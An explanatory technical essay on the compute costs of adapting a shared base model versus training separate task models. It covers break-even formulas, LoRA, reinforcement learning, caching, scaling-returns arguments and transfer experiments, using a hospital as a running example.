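# Fine-tuning a shared base model versus training separate models: compute costs and strategic incentives

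## Shared base models and separately trained models

An organisation that wants AI for several tasks can train a separate model for each task, or adapt one large model with broad abilities to each of them. The choice determines how much computing the systems need in total. It also affects who can afford to build them and which organisations depend on others.

A hospital might want models for ten jobs that involve text, such as summarising discharge notes, assigning billing codes, sorting referrals, translating leaflets and answering routine questions from patients. Each model would be a neural network, which stores everything it has learned in its weights (or parameters), the numbers that training adjusts. If the hospital trains ten models from scratch, each starts from random weights and has to learn English, medical abbreviations and the names of drugs as well as its own job. If the hospital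 instead adapts one general model ten times, that common learning is done only once, by whoever trains the general model.

Both routes produce specialist models, meaning models built for one task or domain. The adapted ones are also derivative models, meaning their weights are derived from another model's weights. Training a separate model can sometimes be cheaper than adapting a shared one. Sorting referrals into departments, for example, requires no knowledge of French or chemistry, so a model that does only this can be far smaller than a general model, and a small model costs less each time the hospital runs it.

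### Pretraining and how to count its cost

Pretraining is the first and broadest stage of training, and it produces the base model. The developer feeds the network an enormous amount of text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and trains it to predict each token from the ones before. Each wrong prediction leads to a small correction to the weights. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the correct next token. Predicting the next word of a discharge letter takes some knowledge of grammar, medicine and what doctors write, which is useful for all ten jobs. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, this stage runs for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

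Researchers measure training compute in FLOP, or floating-point operations; one FLOP is a single addition or multiplication. The usual rule of thumb goes back to Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. Let $N$ be the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. To process one token, the model uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, so a forward pass costs about $2N$ FLOP. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how to correct the weights. That pass costs about twice as much again because, as *CWM* (2025), the report on an open coding model, explains, it computes corrections with respect to both the weights and the inputs. So:

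$$C_{\text{training}} \approx 6ND \qquad\qquad C_{\text{running}} \approx 2N \text{ per token}$$

Suppose the hospital's base model has 1 billion parameters and its developer pretrains it on 20 billion tokens. Pretraining takes $6 \times 10^9 \times 2 \times 10^{10} = 1.2 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP. If the model reads and writes a total of 500 tokens per letter, each letter takes $2 \times 10^9 \times 500 = 10^{12}$ FLOP. The hospital would have to process 120 million letters to use as much compute as pretraining did.

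The hospital example uses toy numbers. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain which models fall under the EU's AI Act. Their annex applies the same formula to a language model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens. The result is about $7.5 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, some 600 times the compute for the hospital's base model, and this is still a small model by current standards.

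Kaplan and colleagues' $2N$ rule omits the tables that turn words into numbers. It also omits the part of the attention mechanism (which relates each token to earlier ones) whose computation grows with the length of the text. As a fraction of $2N$, the missing attention computation is roughly the text length divided by twelve times the model's width, the number of values that represent each token inside the network. In a model as wide as OpenAI's GPT-3 (12,288), it would add a little over 1% for a 2,000-token letter and about two-thirds for a 100,000-token patient file, so $2N$ is a serious underestimate for long documents.

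Mixture-of-experts models need a different correction. Such a model contains many sub-networks, or experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the methods page of a research group that keeps a database of AI models, says to count only the active parameters. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, for instance, has about 30 billion parameters but uses about 3 billion on any one token, and the 3 billion is what goes into both formulas. (The machine still has to hold all 30 billion in memory.)

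### Adapting a base model

Adaptation covers anything that fits a base model to a use. The methods below run roughly from the least training compute to the most.

Prompting uses no training compute. The hospital writes instructions, perhaps with a few good summaries as examples, and puts them in front of each letter. The weights don't change, so the prompt has an effect only when it is included. But if the model processes a 2,000-token prompt afresh each time, that adds $4 \times 10^{12}$ FLOP per letter, four times the compute used for the letter itself.

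The next step up is to train a small add-on and leave the base unchanged. The standard technique is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced at Microsoft in *LoRA*. LoRA freezes each chosen matrix $W$ of the network's weights, adds to it the product of two thin matrices, $BA$, and trains only $B$ and $A$. $B$ starts at zero, so the adapted model initially behaves exactly like the base. The inner dimension of the product, called its rank, determines how much the add-on can express. For GPT-3, Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two could be enough. At rank two, the add-on for a square matrix of 151 million weights has only about 49,000 trainable numbers.

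Using LoRA add-ons with a shared base model mainly saves storage and memory. GPT-3 takes up 350 GB and one of its add-ons about 35 MB. Hu and colleagues calculate that a hundred adapted versions therefore need about 354 GB, compared with 35 TB for a hundred full copies. The hospital could keep one base model in memory and swap add-ons when a letter moves from summarising to billing.

LoRA still uses slightly more than two-thirds of the FLOPs of full fine-tuning, according to Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025). Full fine-tuning does three large multiplications per matrix: one to run the model forward, one to pass the error back to earlier layers and one to calculate the correction to the weights. LoRA can skip only the last, because it must still pass the error back through the frozen base model.

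In full fine-tuning, training can change every weight. If the hospital has 20,000 summaries that its doctors have corrected, at 500 tokens each, one pass over these 10 million tokens takes $6 \times 10^{16}$ FLOP, or one two-thousandth of the compute used for pretraining. LoRA would need about $4 \times 10^{16}$. (The long prompt described above would use the same $6 \times 10^{16}$ after 15,000 letters.) Full fine-tuning has two larger drawbacks. It produces a complete new copy of the model for each job. It also requires storing extra numbers alongside every weight during training, so Thinking Machines estimates that it usually takes about ten times as many chips as running the same model.

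In experiments by Thinking Machines, LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets, provided the add-ons covered all layers of the network. Adapting only the attention layers, as Hu and colleagues had done, gave clearly worse results. LoRA also learned less efficiently once the data exceeded what the add-on could hold. Thinking Machines sells fine-tuning tools and so has an interest in showing that LoRA works well, but it varied the rank from 1 to 512 and searched for the best learning rate in each condition, which is roughly what a fair comparison requires.

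Continued pretraining means training the base model further on a large body of text from one domain. *Dataset Construction for Training LLM to Learn Analog Circuit Knowledge* (Chen et al., 2025) describes it as a further phase on unlabelled text with the same objective, predicting the next token. The hospital would use it to teach the base model general medicine before training it for any particular job. Training on 2 billion tokens of clinical notes and journals takes $1.2 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP, a tenth of the compute for pretraining and 200 times that for the fine-tuning run.

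Continued pretraining can change the weights enough that a model learns the new domain but loses general ability. *ADEPT* (2025) describes this problem, called catastrophic forgetting, as a frequent result of conventional continued pretraining. A common remedy is replay, which mixes some of the old general text into the new training data. *Pre-Training on Software Engineering Texts* (2026) cites an earlier study, TiC-LM, in which a model updated over time with replay performed almost as well as models periodically retrained from scratch, while using less compute. Replay mattered more on general web text than on narrow domains.

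In the reinforcement learning stage, the model produces its own training material. It attempts a task, a scoring rule or a human judge grades the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. For the hospital, the task might be assigning billing codes, where a program can check the answer. Each token of an attempt takes about $2N$ FLOP to generate and another $6N$ to train on. In one experiment, Thinking Machines used roughly 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each. At an assumed 1,000 tokens per attempt, a run of that size on the hospital's model would take about $2.6 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP, which is forty times the fine-tuning run but a fifth of the continued pretraining. Whether this stage takes more compute than continued pretraining therefore depends on the number of attempts. Thinking Machines counts 5.3 million for R1-Zero, a reasoning model from the Chinese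 developer DeepSeek, and that many would take well over the compute of the hospital's continued pretraining.

All this computing may change the model rather little. Thinking Machines argues that the usual reinforcement learning algorithms learn about one bit of information from each attempt, because each attempt receives a single score. A rank-1 add-on has ample capacity for that, and in the company's tests it did as well as full fine-tuning. The $6ND$ rule estimates the compute used, not the information learned.

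In practice, the hospital would rarely start from a raw base model. The developer, the firm that trains the base model, usually fine-tunes it and trains it with reinforcement learning before sharing it. The deployer, the firm that sells the product, then adapts the resulting model. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, recent capability gains have come increasingly from these later stages and from extra computing when the model is used.

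### Distillation and open weights

A model can also learn from another model without inheriting its weights. In distillation, a student model trains on the outputs of a teacher, which is usually larger. The hospital could have an expensive general model write several thousand summaries, then train a small model to imitate them. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that some researchers have got strong results with as few as 1,000 examples from a leading model. Distillation needs an existing teacher, so it can't directly advance the best capabilities, but it can spread them to other models even when the teacher's developer keeps the weights secret.

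The way a developer releases a model determines which of these methods a deployer can use. With open weights, anyone can download the model, run it and apply any of these methods on their own machines. With closed weights, the hospital sends its text to the developer's servers and can prompt the model or use any fine-tuning service the developer sells. A developer cannot recall open weights once others have copied them.

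### How the field came to share models

For most of the history of machine learning, people trained a separate model for each task. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021), a Stanford report, describes how researchers gradually came to share more across applications. They shared learning algorithms from the 1990s and, with deep learning, network designs as well from around 2010. DeepMind's AlphaZero (2017), for example, learned chess, shogi and Go with one algorithm and one general network design, but DeepMind trained a separate set of weights for each game, starting from random values.

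Computer vision researchers had already shared weights from models pretrained on large collections of labelled photographs. The cost of labelling limited the scale of this pretraining, but unlabelled text removed that limit. At the end of 2018, Google released BERT, a model pretrained to fill in missing words that researchers could fine-tune for many language tasks. Bommasani and colleagues date the change in the field's practice to BERT's arrival. GPT-3 followed in 2020 with 175 billion parameters, compared with 1.5 billion for GPT-2. Users could adapt it with a prompt alone, an ability that OpenAI had not specifically trained for.

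The Stanford report called such models "foundation models", which it defined as models trained on broad data that people can adapt to a wide range of tasks. The term means nearly the same as "base model", though many people also apply it to models after fine-tuning. According to the report, almost all of the best language models by 2021 descended from a handful of bases. The report called this homogenisation and described it as both a strength and a hazard, though in 2021 the hazard was more predicted than measured. An improvement in the base reaches every model built on it, but so does a flaw. If the hospital's base misreads an abbreviation, all ten tools may misread it.

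### What sharing changes

Whether sharing a base model reduces total compute depends on how large the separate models would need to be. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) observes that fine-tuning "appears cheap because it avoids the cost of pretraining", but the base model still had to be pretrained. Epoch AI's records therefore include any pretrained base in a model's total training compute and list fine-tuning compute in a separate column. In the hospital example, the ten fine-tuning runs add only half a percent to the compute used to train the base. But training ten models from scratch, each with a tenth of the base's parameters and a tenth of its data, would take only a tenth of the base's compute in total. These figures can't establish whether models that small would be good enough.

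The choice between a shared base model and separate models depends partly on how much general pretraining helps with a given task. Kaplan and colleagues tested their models on kinds of text absent from the training data. Larger models did better on this text too, but a roughly constant penalty remained. Such a penalty is a transfer gap, the part of a task's difficulty that more pretraining on general data would not remove. When the gap is large, a bigger shared base model is a poor substitute for data from the task itself.

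Sharing base models also affects the choices of firms and states. The *International AI Safety Report* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. A hospital will never spend that, and neither will most companies or many governments. They can adapt another developer's model, on terms that the developer sets and might change, or rely on open weights for as long as somebody keeps publishing good ones. They can also pay for their own base model, perhaps a worse one, to avoid depending on anyone. Developers, in turn, must decide how widely to share an expensive model when some of the firms that adapt it may become their competitors.

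## The cost arithmetic of sharing a base model

Let $B$ be the compute that a developer uses to pretrain a base model, $A$ the compute to adapt that base to one task, and $S$ the compute to train one separate model from scratch, all in FLOP. For $n$ tasks, sharing takes $B + nA$ and separate training takes $nS$. Sharing therefore needs less compute when

$$B + nA < nS, \qquad\text{or}\qquad n > \frac{B}{S - A}$$

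The denominator is the compute saved on each task. Sharing reduces total compute only if these savings add up to more than $B$. If adaptation takes as much compute as training a separate model, each task saves nothing, so sharing can't reduce total compute however many tasks there are.

If the hospital could use separate models with a tenth of the base's parameters, each trained on a tenth of its data, it would need 106 jobs, rather than ten, for fine-tuning a shared base to take less compute.

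### Two illustrative cases

The sizes below are also invented, but closer to those of real models. The base has 32 billion active parameters and its developer trains it on 15 trillion tokens, which takes $6 \times 3.2 \times 10^{10} \times 1.5 \times 10^{13} = 2.88 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. For comparison, *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model from a Korean government project that uses 33 billion of its 688 billion parameters on each token, and *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (Sardana, Portes and colleagues, 2024) reports that Meta trained its Llama 3 models on 15 trillion tokens. Adaptation takes 1% of the base's compute, or $2.88 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, enough for continued pretraining on 150 billion tokens.

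Suppose a model with 7 billion parameters, trained on 2 trillion tokens (the amount Meta used for Llama 2), is enough for each task. Training each such model takes $8.4 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, so sharing saves $5.52 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP per task and uses less compute overall from the 53rd task onward. If each separate model instead had to be as capable as the base model, then $S = B$, sharing would save 99% of the compute for each task, and it would use less overall from the second task onward. With ten such tasks, separate training would take about nine times as much compute as sharing.

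The table adds two more sizes of separate model. The last column assumes much lighter adaptation, a fine-tuning run on 10 million tokens.

| Separate model that would do for each task | Compute for each one (FLOP) | Sharing pays from task number, with adaptation at 1% of the base | Sharing pays from task number, with light fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens | $6 \times 10^{21}$ | never | 481 |
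| 7 billion parameters, 2 trillion tokens | $8.4 \times 10^{22}$ | 53 | 35 |
| 7 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | $6.3 \times 10^{23}$ | 5 | 5 |
| 32 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | $2.88 \times 10^{24}$ | 2 | 2 |

So the result depends mostly on how much general ability each task needs. The hospital's referral sorter probably belongs near the top of the table, and a model that answers patients' questions near the bottom.

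Real tasks also differ from one another, so sharing saves compute once the individual savings, $S - A$, sum to more than $B$. Sharing is therefore much more favourable for a mixed set of tasks than for 53 easy ones. One task that needs the full base saves 99% of $B$, and adding a single task that a 7-billion-parameter model could handle is enough to bring the total above $B$. An organisation that has to train a large model anyway can nearly always save training compute by adapting it to its smaller jobs too.

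### How much adaptation to pay for

The 1% figure is an assumption, and developers can choose to spend more. In *Optimal Splitting of Language Models from Mixtures to Specialized Domains*, Seto, Ablin and colleagues at Apple (2026) studied how an organisation should divide a fixed training budget. Their models were all the same size, so they could measure training compute in tokens. The total is $D + K \times D'$, where $D$ is the length of the shared pretraining and each of $K$ copies then trains on $D'$ tokens from its own domain. Because a token of shared training improves all $K$ models, splitting starts to be worthwhile when a domain token improves its own model more than $K$ times as much as a general token would. With a larger total budget, it can be better to continue shared training past that point.

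Seto and colleagues had a budget of 720 billion tokens to train 1.3-billion-parameter models for 16 domains. They used 340 billion tokens in the shared stage, which left about 24 billion for each domain's copy, or 7% as many. Averaged over five specialised kinds of text, the resulting models had 9.3% lower perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) than a single model trained on the general mixture for the whole budget. In tests with smaller budgets, 1.3-billion-parameter models that skipped the shared stage did much worse than models that had one, but at 125 million parameters, skipping it gave the best results.

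The domains in this experiment were clusters of web text, which may behave differently from jobs that somebody needs done, so 7% is only a hint. If it did carry over to the illustrative base, each adaptation would take $2 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, more than twice the compute for a 7-billion-parameter model, and sharing would never pay against models that small. (The adapted models would presumably be much better, though, so the comparison would no longer be between equals.)

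Reinforcement learning can raise the compute needed for adaptation much further. Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* estimates that it added only about 1% to the training compute of the first reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. Its share then grew quickly. A chart from xAI's launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 suggested that reinforcement learning had used as much compute as pretraining. In October 2025, Ord thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not quite reached that level but were probably not far off.

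The effect on total compute depends on whether tasks can share this stage. If the developer runs it once, before anyone adapts the model, its compute counts toward $B$. A stage as large as pretraining would double $B$ and raise the break-even point against 7-billion-parameter models from 53 tasks to 105. If every task needs its own stage of that size, full-size separate models need it as well. Sharing still saves compute from the second task onward, but it can save at most half the compute rather than 99%.

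### Running costs

So far the formula covers training only. A deployer that downloads open weights doesn't pay for $B$ at all, so its training bill is lower with the shared base from the very first task. But it then has to run a larger model. Each token takes $6.4 \times 10^{10}$ FLOP on the 32-billion-parameter base and $1.4 \times 10^{10}$ on the 7-billion-parameter model. The smaller model therefore recovers its extra training compute after

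$$\frac{S - A}{2(N_b - N_s)} = \frac{5.52 \times 10^{22}}{5 \times 10^{10}} \approx 1.1 \times 10^{12} \text{ tokens}$$

where $N_b$ and $N_s$ are the active parameters of the base and the separate model. At 500 tokens a letter, the hospital would have to process 2.2 billion letters. A company serving ten billion tokens a day would get there in under four months. (*The Finetuner's Fallacy* also reports a break-even of about a trillion tokens, for smaller models.)

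For a developer that does pay for the base, running costs belong in the break-even formula. If each task serves $Q$ tokens over the life of its model, sharing pays when

$$n > \frac{B}{S - A - 2(N_b - N_s)Q}$$

At half a trillion tokens per task, the break-even against 7-billion-parameter models rises from 53 tasks to 96. At one trillion tokens it is 554 tasks, and above 1.1 trillion sharing never breaks even. The case for separate models is therefore strongest for narrow products that are heavily used. Heavy use doesn't favor separate models if the task needs a 32-billion-parameter model either way, since $N_b - N_s$ is then zero.

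Developers can also make the base smaller. Sardana and colleagues calculated how to minimise the combined compute of training and running a model of a given quality. They estimate that a developer who expects a 13-billion-parameter model to serve 2 trillion tokens could cut total compute by 17% by training a 7-billion-parameter model on more data instead. A shared base handles the combined use of all its tasks, so the extra training saves compute overall sooner than it would for any one task's model. In their runs, which went up to 10,000 tokens per parameter, small models kept improving with more data, but more slowly than the standard formula predicts, so the 17% may be optimistic.

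### Prompting compared with fine-tuning

A deployer faces a similar trade-off when it chooses between a long prompt and a fine-tuned model. Fine-tuning on $D$ tokens takes $6ND$ FLOP once. A prompt that is longer by $P$ tokens adds $2NP$ FLOP to every call. The two are equal after

$$\frac{6ND}{2NP} = \frac{3D}{P} \text{ calls}$$

The hospital's figure of 15,000 letters (10 million training tokens against a 2,000-token prompt) applies to a model of any size, because size cancels out. Training a LoRA add-on takes two-thirds as much compute, which lowers the figure to 10,000 letters.

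Comparing two different models gives a very different figure. *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning* (2022) tested an 11-billion-parameter model with a small trained add-on against GPT-3 with 41 examples in its prompt. The training took $2.7 \times 10^{16}$ FLOP, about as much as 20 calls to GPT-3, and the smaller model was more accurate (72.4% against 66.6%). But by the formula above, if both methods had used the same model, the break-even would have been about 600 calls. Most of the compute advantage came from GPT-3's size and from the smaller model's design, which halves the computation per token. All the tasks were also classification, which may favour a small model.

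A provider can cache the intermediate results for a repeated prompt so that the model doesn't have to process those tokens again. For GPT-3 with its 41 examples, caching would have cut the compute per call by a factor of about 41, but each call would still have taken about 30 times as much compute as a call to the smaller model.

Prices give a rough idea of how much caching saves today. Anthropic's *Pricing* page lists tokens read from the cache at 10% of the normal input price on most models, 5% on Claude Opus 5.5 and 2.5% on Claude Fable 5.1. If compute fell in proportion, the hospital's break-even would rise from 15,000 calls to 150,000, 300,000 or 600,000. Savings that large require steady traffic, because the cache expires after five minutes or an hour, and filling it costs 1.25 or 2 times the normal price. A hospital with 15,000 letters a year has about five an hour over an eight-hour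 day. With the one-hour cache and the 10% rate, it would pay for the equivalent of 2.4 prompts an hour instead of five, so fine-tuning would break even after about 31,000 letters.

Short prompts may not qualify for caching. According to *Don't Break the Cache* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic cache prompts of at least 1,024 tokens, while Google requires at least 4,096. In the paper's tests on long agent tasks, costs typically fell by 10–45% with prompts of 500 to 2,000 tokens, and by more with longer ones. Caching can't account for all of the saving in that range, because 500-token prompts are too short for any of the three providers to cache.

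### Whether running costs will stay high

Reasoning models use many more tokens per answer. In Ord's example, reinforcement learning let a model make good use of chains of thought about 30 times longer, and most of the improvement came from the extra length. He argues that this cost is worse than a training cost because users pay it every time they want the higher performance, and the developer can't spread it over more customers. If each hospital letter took 15,000 tokens instead of 500 on both models, the 7-billion-parameter model would recover its extra training compute after 74 million letters instead of 2.2 billion.

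Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the cost of any fixed level of ability falls quickly. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to reach roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Because GPT-5.2 had a higher price per token, the cost fell only about threefold in those eight months, or about fivefold a year. Overall, Epoch AI estimates that the cost falls by a factor of "very roughly" 5 to 10 each year. The paper also concedes that much of this decline may come from distilled models, which do better on benchmarks than in other uses, and that models below some size may never have strong general abilities.

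Both can be right, because Ord describes the newest and hardest tasks at any given time, while Epoch AI describes a task that stays the same. The hospital's letters will not get harder every year, so its running costs should fall. A company that always needs the best available model will probably keep paying for long chains of thought.

The choice between shared and separate models depends on whether running a model gets cheaper faster than training one. Better chips make both cheaper and leave the break-even unchanged. Some evidence suggests that running is getting cheaper faster. According to a November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Publications*, capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6 times. If training capacity grew only as much as computing capacity, the illustrative break-even for a deployer would move from 1.1 trillion tokens to nearly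 2 trillion, which favours the larger shared model.

Developers may also move some of the extra computing back into training. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) distinguishes running compute that improves a product for users from running compute that a developer uses in its own training. A developer pays for the second kind once, so it counts as part of $B$ when calculating the costs of sharing.

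### Training once and running many copies

Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue in *Train once, deploy many*, an essay for Epoch AI, that AI has increasing returns to scale because a company can train a model once and run any number of copies, whereas training one person doesn't train the next. By their argument, doubling all the compute more than doubles the output.

Let $T$ be the compute for training, $I$ the compute for running the model, and $f(T, I)$ the output. Their argument has two assumptions. Twice as many copies of the same model produce twice as much, so $f(T, I) = g(T) \cdot I$ for some function $g$. And a developer can trade training against running: if it trains with $x$ times less compute, it can get the same output by spending $x^c$ times more on running the model. For example, it can let a weaker model reason for longer or try several answers. In symbols, $f(T, I) = f(T/x,\;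 I x^c)$. Setting $x = T$ gives

$$f(T, I) = f(1,\; I T^c) = g(1) \cdot I T^c$$

Output is thus proportional to $I T^c$. Erdil and Besiroglu think $c$ is around 1, but are very uncertain. If $c$ is 1, a company that uses $10^{26}$ FLOP for training and another $10^{26}$ for running the model would get four times the output by doubling both.

Any value of $c$ above zero gives increasing returns, and the exact value affects only how large they are. Ord cites estimates that 100 times more pretraining is worth about 1,000 times more running compute, which makes $c$ equal to 1.5. His own estimate for reinforcement learning is that 10,000 times more training is worth only 100 times more running compute, which makes $c$ equal to 0.5. Doubling both inputs would multiply output by 5.7 with the higher value and by 2.8 with the lower. The reinforcement learning estimate is shaky, as Epoch AI points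 out, because Ord read it off a few OpenAI charts, and OpenAI had removed the numbers from the main chart's horizontal axis.

Erdil and Besiroglu's formula extends to the choice between shared and separate models, though they don't make that comparison. Suppose a developer has $n$ similar tasks and splits its compute equally among separate models. Each task gets $T/n$ for training and $I/n$ for running, so total output is proportional to $I T^c / n^c$. One shared model gets all of $T$ and produces $n^c$ times as much, or ten times as much for ten tasks with $c = 1$. This assumes that general training helps each task as much as training aimed at that task would. If only a tenth of the general training helps each task, the advantage in this example disappears. So increasing returns strongly favor sharing among tasks that draw on the same abilities, but only weakly where the transfer gap is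 large.

Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge that the trade-off between compute spent on training a model and on running it usually holds over only a few orders of magnitude. They show that returns can still increase within this limit, because a company that scales up both together keeps the ratio between them within bounds. But returns must stop increasing eventually, since no amount of training will let a model produce a token for less than about one FLOP. For many tasks, this will happen much earlier. For example, better training adds little once a model translates the hospital's leaflets correctly.

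The argument also assumes that prices stay fixed. If AI companies quadruple the supply of translations, the price of a translation will fall, so their revenue will grow less than fourfold. Increasing returns in physical output therefore need not mean increasing returns in revenue.

Erdil and Besiroglu then imagine an economy in which AI systems make computer chips. If $K$ is the stock of chips and $q$ is the share used for training, the stock grows in proportion to $(1-q) K T^c$ and training compute $T$ accumulates at the rate $qK$. Each time $K$ doubles, $T$ also doubles, which raises the growth rate of $K$ by a factor of $2^c$, so growth keeps accelerating. They present this as a toy model in which chips never wear out and the economy reinvests everything it makes. It also assumes that past training never becomes obsolete, which is hard to reconcile with how often developers replace their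 models.

### Replacing the base, and failed runs

Claude Fable 5.1 was at the top of Anthropic's price list in early October 2026, and Epoch AI had tested Fable 5.2 by mid-November. A new version may use the same base model, since a developer can change only the later training stages. But a deployer that wants the new version may have to repeat its adaptation even if the base hasn't changed.

Suppose an organisation goes through $R$ bases in a period and adapts each of them to all its tasks, while separate models, once trained, stay good enough. Sharing then pays when

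$$n > \frac{RB}{S - RA}$$

With one replacement ($R = 2$), the break-even against 7-billion-parameter models rises from 53 tasks to 219. With two replacements, sharing never saves compute, because adapting the base three times for a task already takes more compute than training a separate model for it. If the developer keeps the base and changes only the later stages once, the organisation repeats $A$ but nobody repeats $B$, and the break-even is 110 tasks. Replacements matter much less for tasks that need the full base, where sharing saves compute from the fourth task even after two replacements.

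Better training methods reduce this effect. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*, a forum post, puts algorithmic progress at roughly a threefold gain in effective compute a year. If a developer used all of that gain to rebuild an equally good base a year later, and the compute needed for adaptation fell at the same rate, replacing the base once would raise the break-even point to 85 tasks rather than 219. In practice, developers tend to use such gains to build a better model.

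These figures are also the least favourable to sharing. If separate models go out of date as fast as the base, $R$ applies to both sides and cancels, and the break-even is 53 again. A hospital with open weights can keep an old base that still meets its needs. It has less choice with a closed model, because the developer can withdraw the old version.

Failed training runs also raise $B$. If a developer needs two full attempts to get a usable base, the break-even against 7-billion-parameter models rises from 53 tasks to 105, and against full-size models from two to three. Training runs for separate models can fail too, and both routes also use compute on experiments before the final run. If failures and experiments multiply the compute for every kind of training by the same factor, the break-even doesn't change. A failed base run is still more disruptive, because it delays every task waiting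 for it, while a failed 7-billion-parameter run delays one task and wastes 3% as much compute.

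## Controlled experiments on fine-tuning and training from scratch

The break-even formula takes the size of the separate model and the amount of adaptation as given. Researchers can measure how much the shared base helps by training two otherwise identical models on the same task data, one from random weights and one from a pretrained base. These experiments are far smaller than commercial training runs, but they hold model size and network design fixed, which comparisons of finished products almost never do.

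### Loss on held-out text

Most of these experiments measure loss on held-out text, which is text from the task's domain that was left out of training. The loss for each token is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the actual next token, and researchers average this over the whole text. An average loss of 1.0 corresponds to a typical probability of about 37%, and a loss 2% lower corresponds to about 37.5%. The loss never reaches zero because no model can predict every token.

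Loss registers small improvements that a pass-or-fail test would miss, but it is a weaker guide to how well a model does useful work. Most words in a discharge summary are easy to predict, so a model that gets one drug dose wrong may have almost the same loss as a model that gets it right. Seto and colleagues' domain models had 9.3% lower perplexity ($e$ raised to the loss) on specialised text, but scored only 1.5–2% better on general question-answering tests. Losses on different kinds of text also aren't comparable, because some text is inherently less predictable. So a lower loss can show that one model predicts doctors' letters better than another, but it can't show whether either model writes letters a doctor would sign.

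### How much data pretraining replaces

The classic experiment is in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, by Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI (2021). They trained models to predict Python code in three ways: from scratch, after pretraining on English text, and after pretraining on an equal mix of text and code in other programming languages. They varied both model size and the amount of Python over four orders of magnitude, and trained each model until its loss on held-out Python stopped improving.

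They expressed the benefit of pretraining as an amount of data. Suppose a pretrained model reaches some loss after fine-tuning on $D_F$ characters of Python. A model of the same size trained from scratch would need more Python to reach that loss, and the extra amount is the "effective data transferred", $D_T$. For models pretrained on text, the results fit

$$D_T = 1.9 \times 10^4 \times D_F^{0.18} \times N^{0.38}$$

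where $N$ is the number of parameters, leaving out those that encode the vocabulary and word positions.

For a model with 40 million parameters and 300,000 characters of Python, $D_F^{0.18}$ is about 9.7 and $N^{0.38}$ is about 774, so $D_T$ is about 142 million characters, or 470 times the Python the model had. Hernandez and colleagues' chart labels the same case as roughly 1,000 times. A twofold discrepancy is unremarkable for a formula fitted over such a wide range, but it means the formula is only good for rough estimates.

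The multiplier shrinks as task data grows. The formula gives a multiplier of 470 for 300,000 characters and 72 for 3 million. The multiplier grows with model size, and making the model ten times larger increases the data transferred about as much as fine-tuning on a hundred times more Python. Models trained from scratch on a small dataset stopped improving once they were large enough, whereas pretrained ones kept getting better with size. *Towards Engineering Scaling Laws with Pretraining Data Composition* (2026) compared particle-physics models of twelve sizes, with and without pretraining. Pretraining that included simulations of hypothetical new physics helped at every size, and it also helped larger models more.

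If the formula for Python also applied to the hospital's letters, a model with 1 billion parameters trained from scratch would need about 30 times as much data to match a pretrained one fine-tuned on the hospital's 10 million tokens (perhaps 40 million characters). Medical English is closer to general English than Python is, so the true multiplier may well be higher. But nobody measured it, and Hernandez and colleagues were unsure whether the formula would hold for other combinations of pretraining and fine-tuning data.

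The apparent transfer from English to Python could have been ordinary training on Python already present in the English text. Before fine-tuning, the models performed about as well as they would have if trained from scratch on an amount of Python equal to 0.3% of the text. Hernandez and colleagues therefore added that much Python to the pretraining data. If hidden Python had explained the result, the effective data should have doubled. It rose 4.5-fold, which suggests that most of the original benefit came from the English.

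Pretraining on the half-code mix transferred more. In the 40-million-parameter case, the formula for that mix puts the transfer at about 1,800 times the fine-tuning data. Even so, Hernandez and colleagues had expected other programming languages to help more, and they took this as a sign of how valuable data from the task itself is.

The formula fits the results only when task data is scarce. Hernandez and colleagues define "low data" as no more than a tenth of $D(N)$, the amount of Python data a model of size $N$ needs to get within about 1% of the loss it would reach with unlimited Python data.

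The comparison also leaves out the compute for pretraining, which matters to anyone who has to train the base model. The pretraining text had 24 billion characters, about 170 times as many as the 142 million characters of Python that it replaced in the example. Even if the from-scratch model went over its Python ten times, the upper end of what Hernandez and colleagues observed for large datasets, one pass over the text would still process 17 times as many characters. So for a single task with plentiful data, training on that data takes less compute than building a base model. Pretraining is worthwhile in this example if Python is hard to get, or if dozens of tasks share the base.

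### When pretraining hurts

Pretraining made the smallest models worse when Python data was plentiful. With more than about 100 million characters of Python, models with 1 million parameters did better when trained from scratch, and pretrained models of the same size never caught up, even with 10 or 100 times $D(N)$. Hernandez and colleagues called this ossification, meaning that the weights seem to settle into a state suited to English and then adapt poorly to other data.

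The training settings could partly explain this. Hernandez and colleagues tuned them for training from scratch on English and tried only a few other learning rates for fine-tuning. They also thought it entirely possible that large models would behave differently.

A much larger comparison suggests that the problem persists in larger models, although it appears only with far more data. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025) ran 774 training experiments on multilingual models for *ATLAS*. In one set, they trained 2-billion-parameter models on a single language, starting either from random weights or from a base model pretrained on many languages. The pretrained models led at first, but the models trained from scratch overtook them after 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language.

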